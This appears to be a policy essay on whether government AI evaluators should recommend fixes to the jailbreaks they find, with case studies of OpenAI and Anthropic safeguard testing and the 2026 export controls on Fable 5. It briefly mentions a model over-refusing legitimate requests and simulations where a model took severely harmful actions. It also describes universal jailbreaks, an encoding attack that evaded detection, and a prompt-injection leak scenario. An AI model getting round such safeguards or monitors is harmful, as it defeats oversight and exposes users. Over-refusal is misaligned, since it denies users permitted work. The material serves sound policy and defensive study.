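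In later simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. The UK institute could not check the improvement before release, because it did not have the new model.

### Remedy and retest

When the developer chooses a remedy, it again knows more than the evaluator about most of what matters: the cost of each change, the other products that depend on the same component, and the work its engineers would have to postpone. But the evaluator knows how it would try to get around the change.

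The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in 2025. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's code, and to others by correcting how its systems enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. It also closed several gaps the institute had found in the product's configuration, through which harmful material could enter or leave unchecked.

Anthropic patched the weakness that involved false notes. But when testers built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the usual detection methods missed them, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Blocking only that encoding would have been quicker, but testers could probably have found another.

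Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argued in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that organisations need to track and rank findings, apply mitigations and verify that the fixes do not cause new problems. They considered red-teaming without that process merely "performative". Their advice is for organisations that run their own tests, but a government evaluator has the same reason to want a retest. If the evaluator had recommended the fix, it would also be checking its own advice.

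A retest can fail for mundane reasons. After the UK institute found its six-hour universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The version it then gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards.

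The next model went through several rounds of attack and repair. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long hacking tasks, and they did not appear to reduce its performance on public benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The testers had information that real attackers lack, such as the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, so an outsider would probably need longer to find a jailbreak.

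A useful retest also has to go beyond the original attack, because safeguards that stop it may still fail against new ones. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reran old cyber jailbreaks and systematically varied established attacks, but none of these produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. It then searched for new techniques and found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations for these and kept testing. Its chapter on Astra's safeguards describes tests by outside organisations, but none by the UK institute.

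The number of trials also matters. If an attack fails in all 50 trials after a fix, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

The table shows what the evaluators did in each documented case.

| Case | What the evaluator did | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI reported; OpenAI mentions no advice or retest | Within one business day |
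| OpenAI's biological safeguards, May–August 2025 | UK institute reported and retested; its meetings with OpenAI probably included advice | Repeated rounds over about three months; no times for individual fixes |
| Anthropic's classifiers, up to September 2025 | CAISI and the UK institute reported, tested successive versions and gave their views on evidence, monitoring and rapid response | Not published |
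| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK institute reported; it could not verify the final fix | Not published |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon researchers found the jailbreak; CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Under three weeks |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK institute reported and tested again over several rounds | OpenAI had addressed the specific jailbreaks by launch |

There is good evidence that evaluators report vulnerabilities and retest, but much less that they recommend fixes. The clearest example of government involvement in a fix is the Fable 5 case, where Anthropic trained a new classifier while "working closely with the government". Anthropic does not say which agency helped or what it contributed. The company has also built a classifier for nuclear misuse in partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons.

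The evaluators describe their own work in general terms. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists helping developers strengthen their systems as one of two purposes of this work. NIST (2025) credited CAISI's research and evaluations with leading to concrete security improvements, which could be true even if CAISI only reported what it found.

These cases don't establish how much advice evaluators give. Developers wrote most of the accounts and have little reason to mention when someone else suggested a fix. CAISI's recent work is especially hard to judge. Transformer reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may have left out its findings.

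### Why a patch rarely settles the matter

Unlike a missing check in ordinary software, a jailbreak usually can't be fixed by correcting a single line of code. The model learned its behaviour from a huge number of examples, and its developer can make a bad response less likely but can't rule it out. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

A narrow fix can also fail to block close variants of an attack. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but a reworded version might get through more often. The developer can train against a wider class of attacks, but more harmless requests will then resemble something in that class. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than the old one did.

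Retraining a model also has side effects. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reduced unnecessary refusals in biology. On its tests, the share of harmless requests that the model answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%, but the share of the most dangerous requests that it handled safely fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. Astra then reached 99.8% on the dangerous requests while answering 97.8% of the harmless ones, which is better than GPT-5.5 on both measures. Developers can therefore improve safety and usefulness together over time, but a quick repair to a finished model often has to worsen one to improve the other.

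The developer also has to decide where to put the remedy. For the agent in the hotel-page example, there are at least four places:

- Training: retrain the model, which would help with every task but works only most of the time.
- Filters: have a second model check pages for hidden instructions, or check outgoing messages for private data. The developer can update a filter quickly, but filters have false alarms.
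- Tool permissions: add the confirmation step, which would work even when the model has been fooled, though the agent could do less by itself.
- Account monitoring: look for suspicious patterns over many sessions and restrict the accounts responsible. This is more useful against a user who is trying to misuse a model than against a malicious web page, whose author may have no account.

OpenAI uses a similar mix of safeguards against misuse. It trains GPT-5.6 to refuse, and a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking for a slower model to examine. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, other classifiers watch the model's internal activity and can pause an answer before the user sees the rest of it. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts, and it limits the most sensitive abilities to users it has vetted.

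When a model has several layers of safeguards, a hole in one may not matter much. One universal jailbreak that OpenAI found by automated search barely reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded only 10% of the time, and after further mitigations that fell to zero.

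An evaluator that tests one layer with the others switched off can therefore report a real weakness and still be wrong about the best place to fix it. The UK institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards with account bans disabled, which made its work faster. By the end of the project, finding a universal attack that evaded the full set of checks took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The institute recognised that, in ordinary use, those warnings would probably have led OpenAI to ban the attacker before the attack was ready.

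### What a stricter filter costs

The hardest part of choosing a remedy is often deciding how much inconvenience to accept. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. The developer can choose between two filters.

| | Stricter filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Harmful requests stopped per day | 95 | 80 |
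| Harmless requests blocked per day | About 50,000 | About 5,000 |

The stricter filter stops 15 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or 3,000 for each extra harmful one. This may be worthwhile if the harmful requests are for help with a biological weapon, but probably not if they are for something an attacker could easily find elsewhere.

An evaluator without traffic data cannot tell which filter is better. It might test both on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The stricter filter would catch about 190 of the harmful requests and wrongly block about one harmless request. The looser filter would catch about 160 and probably wrongly block none. The stricter filter looks much better on that test because half of the test requests are harmful, compared with one in 100,000 in real traffic.

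The answer also changes with the amount of misuse. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, the stricter filter would stop 1,500 more of them and wrongly block about 30 more harmless requests for each one. Even the developer has to estimate the number of harmful requests, since it does not see every one that its filters miss.

How much help an attacker needs also matters. OpenAI expects that someone trying to cause serious biological harm would need repeated help over many steps. If an attacker had to get three separate requests past the filter, and each request's chance of success were independent of the others, the stricter filter would let all three through once in 8,000 attempts and the looser one once in 125. The looser filter might then be good enough, particularly if the developer bans accounts after a few blocked requests. But the chances are not independent for someone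 with a universal jailbreak, because a method that gets one request past the filter will probably work for the next.

When a filter wrongly blocks a request, the harm to the user depends on what happens next. If Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to a weaker model, so the user still gets some kind of answer and loses less than if the work simply stopped. The developer can therefore make a strict filter more tolerable by changing another part of the product, but an evaluator that looks only at the filter may miss this option.

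Real measurements show the same trade-off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguards on two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, which means the rate of wrong refusals rose nearly fivefold. These rates come from a set of test questions, so multiplying them by OpenAI's daily traffic would not give the number of people affected.

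Outsiders often know a monitor's detection rate but not its false-alarm rate. OpenAI reported that its monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test, but it gave no false-alarm rate with these figures. Anyone who recommended a stricter cybersecurity monitor because 80.6% looks low would not know how many harmless requests it would wrongly flag.

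The developer has better information than the evaluator, but it is not neutral, because it loses customers when it blocks harmless requests, while other people suffer most of the damage from the harmful requests it lets through. An evaluator could correct for this bias if it had the traffic data. A developer that wants useful advice could share daily totals and false-alarm rates without handing over anyone's conversations.

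### Recommending an outcome instead of a design

An evaluator that cannot choose between filters can still recommend a result and leave the design to the developer. For the travel agent, it might recommend that text on a web page should cause a leak in fewer than 1% of trials, including trials with new variants of the attack. The company could meet this target with a confirmation step, a list of permitted addresses, retraining or some combination. Because the target includes new variants, the company could not meet it just by blocking the passage that the evaluator planted.

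An agent can meet a target for safety alone by becoming less useful. An agent that refuses to read web pages would never leak data because of one, but it would be useless for booking hotels. OpenAI acknowledged a milder version of this problem with GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the Astra family. Luna resisted jailbreaks much better than earlier models, but some of its higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse more requests, including legitimate ones. An outcome recommendation therefore needs a second measure, such as the share of ordinary bookings that the agent still completes. The evaluator could ask the company to measure this and decide how much of a drop to accept.

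The evaluator still has to choose the first number, and choosing 1% is a judgement about acceptable risk. A strict report-only rule would probably forbid the evaluator from proposing a target, even though a target does not specify the product's design. Under such a rule, the evaluator could report that the success rate was 28% before the fix and 3% after it, and the company would have to decide whether 3% was low enough.

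An evaluator can avoid choosing a number by listing possible remedies. The list is most useful if the evaluator adds what it knows about each remedy, such as which ones it bypassed and how long that took. The developer can then combine this with its own figures on cost and traffic.

Recommending a single specific fix makes the most sense when only one fix is reasonable. For example, if harmful material can enter a product through a route that skips the checks, the fix is to check that route. But in such cases the finding already makes the fix obvious, so the recommendation adds little. When several fixes are plausible and choosing between them is difficult, a recommendation could help more but is also more likely to be wrong.

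The evaluator can best address this problem with its experience of other companies. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests on frontier models, and the institute has used inside access to attack the safeguards of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Each developer knows its own system far better than the institute does, but it rarely sees in detail how a competitor's safeguards failed. If an evaluator has seen a narrow patch fail at one company and a redesign succeed at another, it can warn a third company against the patch without having seen any of that company's traffic. It would have to keep the advice general enough to protect the first two companies' secrets. Small developers would probably gain the most, because they have fewer security specialists and are less likely to be able to fix a flaw within one business day.

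## Whether an evaluator can judge a remedy it proposed

An evaluator that tells a company how to fix a model may later have to test the fixed model. Suppose it recommends that the travel agent ask its user before sending data to a new address. The company adds the step, and the evaluator runs the hotel-page attack again. If data still leaks, the evaluator has to report that its own advice failed. The argument that this compromises its independence has three premises:

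1. An evaluator that proposes a remedy gains a stake in the remedy's success.
2. The same evaluator later tests the repaired system.
3. A tester with a stake in the result gives a less reliable verdict.

If all three are true, an evaluator that only reports weaknesses will judge repairs better than one that also recommends them. Auditors call the problem of judging one's own work the self-review threat, which the international code of ethics for accountants describes as the danger that accountants will not properly evaluate their own earlier judgements when new work relies on them. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to check their own work less sceptically than other people's.

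### How much the stake matters

A government evaluator earns nothing when a fix works, so its stake in the fix is mostly reputational. That stake grows as its advice gets more specific. An evaluator that listed four possible remedies loses little if the one the company chooses fails, but an evaluator that recommended only the confirmation step looks foolish if users click through it.

An evaluator's reputation for breaking systems can also counter any bias toward approving its own remedy. A red team that has got past every system it tested has some reason to want to get past the next one, even if that system was repaired on its advice. An evaluator that depends on voluntary access has a reason to please the developer whether or not it recommends fixes. A report-only rule would leave both biases in place.

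In practice, evaluators often do not retest a system after it is repaired. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent attack mentions no retest by CAISI, and the UK institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. If the evaluator never tests the repair, it makes no judgment that its own advice could bias, though the company also loses a useful check.

Whether an evaluator's stake in its own remedy distorts its verdict depends on how much judgement the test requires. If the evaluator replays a fixed set of attacks and counts how many succeed, it has little room to favour its own remedy. But it also has to choose new attacks, and a team that believes in asking users for confirmation may not think of a web page that persuades them to approve a leak.

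Suppose an evaluator recommends 100 fixes, and 30 of them have a hole that it overlooked. A new team that misses 30% of holes would approve 9 of those 30 flawed fixes. The original team has already failed to think of these holes once, and if it misses 80% of them again, it would approve 24.

A report-only rule would solve only part of this problem. An evaluator that reported the leak without proposing a remedy would still retest the system with the same people and habits. Sending a different team to do the retest would help whether or not evaluators may recommend fixes.

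The developer tests its own repair whether or not evaluators may recommend fixes, and it has far more at stake than the evaluator. A slightly biased retest by an outsider is worth having if the alternative is the developer's word alone.

### Auditors and inspectors who leave the fix to the company

The strictest rule on advice is in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for organisations that certify companies' management systems. Certifiers already follow it when they audit AI companies' procedures for managing AI. The 2015 edition tells auditors to discuss each failure with the client but to "refrain from suggesting the cause of nonconformities or their solution". An auditor can therefore go no further than level 2 on the six-level scale, which is explaining how to reproduce the problem. The auditor would be barred from saying that the travel agent cannot reliably tell its user's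 request from the text of a web page, because that would suggest a cause.

Under the standard, the client works out the cause and proposes a correction. The certifier decides whether the correction is acceptable and checks that it worked. The standard bars certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems, and it lists self-review among the threats to their impartiality. But auditors may point out opportunities for improvement, and generic information doesn't count as consultancy if it doesn't include a solution for a particular client. An AI evaluator under the same rule could therefore tell a company that narrow patches often fail, but couldn't tell it which patch to replace.

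Certifiers need this rule more than CAISI does. Their clients pay them, and other companies rely on their certificates. A certifier that sold a client a fix and then approved it would profit twice, and the certificate would be less reliable. CAISI doesn't sell advice or issue certificates.

Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also leave the remedy to the company. An inspector who has seen problems gives the company a Form 483 at the end of a factory visit. The underlying statute requires inspectors to report in writing any "conditions or practices observed" that point to contamination or insanitary production. It neither requires nor forbids them to suggest remedies. On the form, the FDA describes the contents as observations, not its final decision, and invites the company to explain what corrective action it has taken or plans to take.

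FDA officials then review the company's answer. If it doesn't satisfy them, they can send a warning letter. In their letters to drug manufacturers, they often recommend hiring a qualified consultant. The FDA doesn't need to say much about how to design a repair because manufacturers can buy that advice from someone else.

### Investigators who recommend but do not regulate

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It routinely recommends remedies but cannot enforce them. By its own count, recipients have acted favourably on more than 80% of its recommendations. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation addressed to the department within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it completely, partly or not at all, and giving reasons for a refusal. The law does not require airlines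 or manufacturers to reply.

The NTSB engages in a form of self-review when it judges responses to its own recommendations, but it publishes both the recommendations and the replies, which makes its judgments easier to check. It can close a recommendation as "acceptable alternate action" when the recipient has solved the problem another way, or as "reconsidered" when the recipient has persuaded the board that its advice was mistaken. An AI evaluator could easily adopt both categories, which would let it admit without embarrassment that the developer had a better idea.

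The 80% figure shows that advice without legal force can be influential, but not that the remedies worked. The board itself decides which responses are acceptable, and it may avoid recommending measures nobody would adopt.

The NTSB also doesn't decide whether a repaired aircraft is safe to fly. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, it made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in September 2019, but the FAA decided when the plane could return to service. CAISI has no equivalent of the FAA, so if it recommends a fix and then retests the model, its result may be the only outside assessment of whether the fix works.

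In Senate testimony, Herr (2024) traced the NTSB from a civil aviation body of the 1920s to the 1970s, through serious fights over its membership, size and independence. In 1974, Congress took it out of the Transportation Department so that it could criticise other agencies. Congress was worried about investigators answering to the regulator, but did not object to their giving advice.

### Advice kept apart from enforcement

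The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) funds free safety advice for employers, mainly small businesses. State agencies and universities provide the consultants, who visit when an employer asks, identify hazards and suggest ways to correct them. OSHA's regulations require the consultants to do this work "independently of any OSHA enforcement activity".

Consultants generally may not give OSHA the employer's name or the visit file for use in enforcement. Their advice doesn't bind a later OSHA inspector, so an employer that followed bad advice can still receive a citation. The inspector has no reason to defend advice that someone else gave.

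The separation has limits. A consultant may return to check whether the employer corrected a hazard, which is self-review, although a later inspector can disagree. If the employer does not correct a serious hazard in the time allowed, the consultant must report it to the enforcement authorities. The advice is optional only in that the employer can remove the hazard another way.

OSHA's arrangement would suit an AI evaluator that also had power over releases, such as the NSA under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill. One office could help developers design fixes, and another could judge those fixes without seeing the advice. CAISI needs less separation because it has no enforcement power, but some separation could still improve its retests.

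### A board to investigate AI incidents

Several members of Congress want a body like the NTSB to investigate cyber and AI incidents. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 18 November 2026, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board and set conflict-of-interest rules for its members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov adds that the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing incidents, and that nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings.

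The self-review threat would be small for most of the board's work, because the board would investigate systems that other people had designed. The threat would arise when an incident happened again after a company had followed the board's advice.

A bigger concern is that the board would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises companies on security and tells federal civilian agencies what to patch. In June, CISA ordered those agencies to prioritise patches by risk. If hackers broke into an agency that had followed the order, the board would have to decide whether its own parent organisation had given bad instructions. Congress removed the NTSB from the Transportation Department to avoid this kind of conflict.

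Senator Ed Markey's rival bill, from September 2026, would avoid this problem by creating an independent board. Its investigators could subpoena evidence and would have to publish their findings and recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. They would also examine failures of regulatory oversight. The president would appoint the board's five members, and the Senate would confirm them. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* notes that AI companies now largely investigate their own incidents. Critics see this as a conflict of interest, and it is a far worse one than an evaluator's attachment to its own advice.

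The Cyber Safety Review Board, an earlier body, also combined investigation with recommendations. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and its first two reviews made multiple recommendations to federal agencies and the private sector, according to a statement at a US Senate hearing. The board had no statutory basis and no subpoena power. The Trump administration dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon hack of telecoms companies. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, attributes the NTSB's much longer life to its basis in law passed by Congress. CAISI has no statutory basis either, so an administration that disliked its advice could close it in the same way.

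### Private verifiers who recommend and then approve

The self-review threat is more serious in plans for private auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would have required large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". CAISI's director would have licensed these organizations and received their reports, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. CAISI would therefore have supervised recommendations made by others. Transformer pointed out that the draft did not require developers to follow them.

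The US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the verifiers but has a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security supervise them. It requires them only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies meet those thresholds. The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

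At least every six months, the verifier would send the developer and the government a report on any weaknesses in the developer's control of catastrophic risks, with recommended corrective actions. Three deadlines follow:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
- Within another seven days, the verifier signs an opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
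- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes the opinion.

This is self-review written into law, since the verifier judges the response to its own advice. The verifier would also often have to judge that response before there was anything to test. If the developer intended to retrain a model over two months, the verifier would have a week to judge the plan. Judging a plan leaves much more room for bias than counting successful attacks.

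The developer could still reject a recommendation. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failures such as denying access or missing a report, not for declining advice. But it also requires the Commerce Department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which could make some recommendations binding. The earlier U.S. House draft had the same clause.

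The verifier's licence would depend on how its advice turned out. Under both texts, the government must revoke the licence if a model that the verifier approved fails to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The FRONTIER Act lets the verifier keep its licence if it shows that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out the remedy. The draft had no such exception.

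While the verifier is writing its report, the exception gives it a reason to recommend too much, since it could lose the licence if it left out a remedy. Once the developer has done everything the verifier recommended, finding that the fix was inadequate would threaten the verifier's business, so it would have a financial reason not to check the fix very carefully.

The bill has some protections against this. A verifier that decides its earlier recommendations are no longer adequate would have to report that within seven days. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings or how the developer carried out the verifier's recommendations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. But the bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules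 to regulation, and the developer would choose its own verifier.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has even fewer protections. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, voluntarily committed to using external auditors or evaluators. The National Law Review notes that the accord does not define who qualifies as independent or require the companies to publish the results. An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient even if it never recommends a fix. A government evaluator at least does not depend on the developer's fees.

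### Ways to reduce the conflict

An evaluator could assign one team to advise and another to retest. The second team would receive the finding and the repaired model, but not the recommendation, at least until it had chosen its attacks. The UK institute could probably do this for its most important tests. CAISI would find it harder because its teams are small and specialised. Splitting a team of five people who understand agent hijacking, for example, might leave neither half able to do the job well.

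A second evaluator would provide more independence. CAISI and the UK institute have tested the same companies' safeguards, so one could advise and the other retest. But they share methods and may share blind spots, and both need developers to give them access. Anthropic's refusal to give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before release shows that a developer could easily prevent the second test. The FRONTIER Act's extra assessments could help, because the Under Secretary could order one from a different licensed verifier.

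If the evaluator published its reasons for a recommendation and the retest results, outside experts could check them for mistakes. Some details would also help attackers, so the evaluator might have to delay publication or show the full record only to trusted reviewers. CAISI would need a change of policy to publish this material, because the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments in June, according to Transformer.

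If the evaluator recommended only an outcome, such as a maximum leak rate, it would have no design of its own to defend, but it might still be slow to admit that its target was too loose.

A less demanding precaution is to decide in advance what would count as failure. Before it sees the repaired agent, the evaluator could write down the attacks it will replay, the number of trials, the time it will spend on new attacks and the highest leak rate it would accept. A poor result would then be hard to excuse. Germer (2026) made a related point about the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

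For most vulnerabilities, a written test plan and a full log of the results would probably be enough. A separate team or a second evaluator makes more sense when the danger is severe, the advice was specific and the retest depends heavily on judgement. The self-review threat is a better reason to change who does the retest than to bar the evaluator from recommending fixes.

### Few outsiders have the skills

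The comparison with other fields is weakest on expertise. ISO auditors can refuse to suggest a solution because the client can hire a consultant who will, and drug manufacturers can also hire one after an FDA inspection. A developer facing a new kind of jailbreak has far fewer sources of help, because most people who know how to repair a frontier model's safeguards work for the developer's competitors. A report-only rule would therefore hinder an AI developer much more than ISO's rule hinders a company with poor quality procedures.

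Supporters of private verifiers disagree about how much expertise is available. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the FRONTIER Act would draw on industry specialists' expertise and greater capacity. But Fathom, the group that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, says in its Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that only a few independent labs are working on the problem and that the science is nowhere near what serious oversight needs. This admission is more credible because Fathom supports the idea. Licensing may attract more people to the field, but it cannot supply them in the first year.

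Available experts often come from the developers. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. According to Transformer, in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's head, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. A strict rule on past ties to the industry would exclude many of the people best able to judge a fix. ISO's standard suggests a two-year gap before someone who advised a client may audit it, and an AI developer may replace its flagship model several times in that period.

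The shortage of outside experts also makes it harder to keep evaluators from reviewing their own fixes. If only a handful of people outside a company can recommend a good fix, the same people may be the only ones who can check it. Letting them advise the company improves its fixes but leaves fewer independent people to test them.

Accident investigation is also much slower than AI development. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) notes that investigations of plane crashes and oil spills can take years. An AI evaluator that took even one year to recommend a fix might be writing about a model no longer in use. The need to work quickly puts pressure on an evaluator to retest with whichever team is free.

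AI evaluators have one advantage over investigators in the other fields because they can repeat their tests. An evaluator can run the same attack hundreds of times on the old and repaired models, while the NTSB cannot repeat a crash to see whether its recommendation would have helped. If the evaluator keeps the logs, another team can later check its count of successful attacks. That team can also run its own attacks for as long as the developer keeps the model available.

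## When a recommendation works as an order

CAISI cannot order a company to change a model, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on most commercial technology. A developer that refuses CAISI's advice may wonder what the rest of the department will do. If Commerce is likely to restrict the model, the advice is regulation in practice, without the safeguards that normally come with regulation.

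When a US agency makes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft, invite public comment, state its reasons and defend them in court if someone sues. An agency that gets the same result with a private suggestion can skip these steps, and the developer's customers and competitors may never learn of the suggestion. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) makes this objection to the Trump administration's approach to AI, which it describes as relying on voluntary deals and broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking.

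A rule that evaluators may only report vulnerabilities does not reduce the government's power to punish. Suppose CAISI tells the travel company only that its agent leaks data in 14 of 50 trials. The company still has to worry about the Commerce Department, and it also has to guess whether a confirmation step would be enough or whether officials expect it to cut off the agent's access to email. A stated remedy at least gives the company something definite to accept, refuse or challenge.

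The government's treatment of two Anthropic models in June 2026 offers evidence for both arguments.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to powerful models. The director of the NSA would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The agencies had to consult NIST, but the order did not mention CAISI.

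The disclaimer of licensing in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers only section 3 of the order. An agency could still use the powers it already had under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also gives companies no right to enforce the order in court.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK institute and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

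Amazon's researchers, not a government evaluator, then found the narrower jailbreak that started the dispute. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos.

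The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models found the same flaws, which also supports its account. The company ran those tests itself, but the government never publicly identified a specific threat.

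By Sacks's account, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not think a narrow jailbreak justified a withdrawal. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who later told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to ...". During those hours, the request was a recommendation that Anthropic was legally free to refuse.

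The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and the department threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

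Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. The letter had the force of a binding remedy (level 6) without clearly stating that a particular weakness existed (level 1).

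The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions whether letting someone send prompts to a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the model itself. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, but noted that export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. Anthropic had to comply before any court could rule on whether Commerce had the authority to issue the order.

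### What satisfied the government

The government's demands changed over the following two weeks. White House officials at first told WIRED that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the guardrails on any of its frontier models, according to Lau and colleagues. Security experts said this might be impossible. Commerce eventually settled for a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, along with promises about Anthropic's future conduct.

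Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June, allowing about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories to use Mythos. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", but he reserved the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved users at any time.

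A second letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos would stay limited to approved American organisations. Lutnick warned that the department could reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments.

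In its own published version of the commitments, Anthropic said it would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. These commitments cover far more than the flaw that Amazon reported. Anthropic presented them as partly a continuation of earlier work, so it is unclear how many the government had demanded.

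Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. In a post quoted by the Miami Herald, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", even though the June order had disclaimed any authority for mandatory preclearance.

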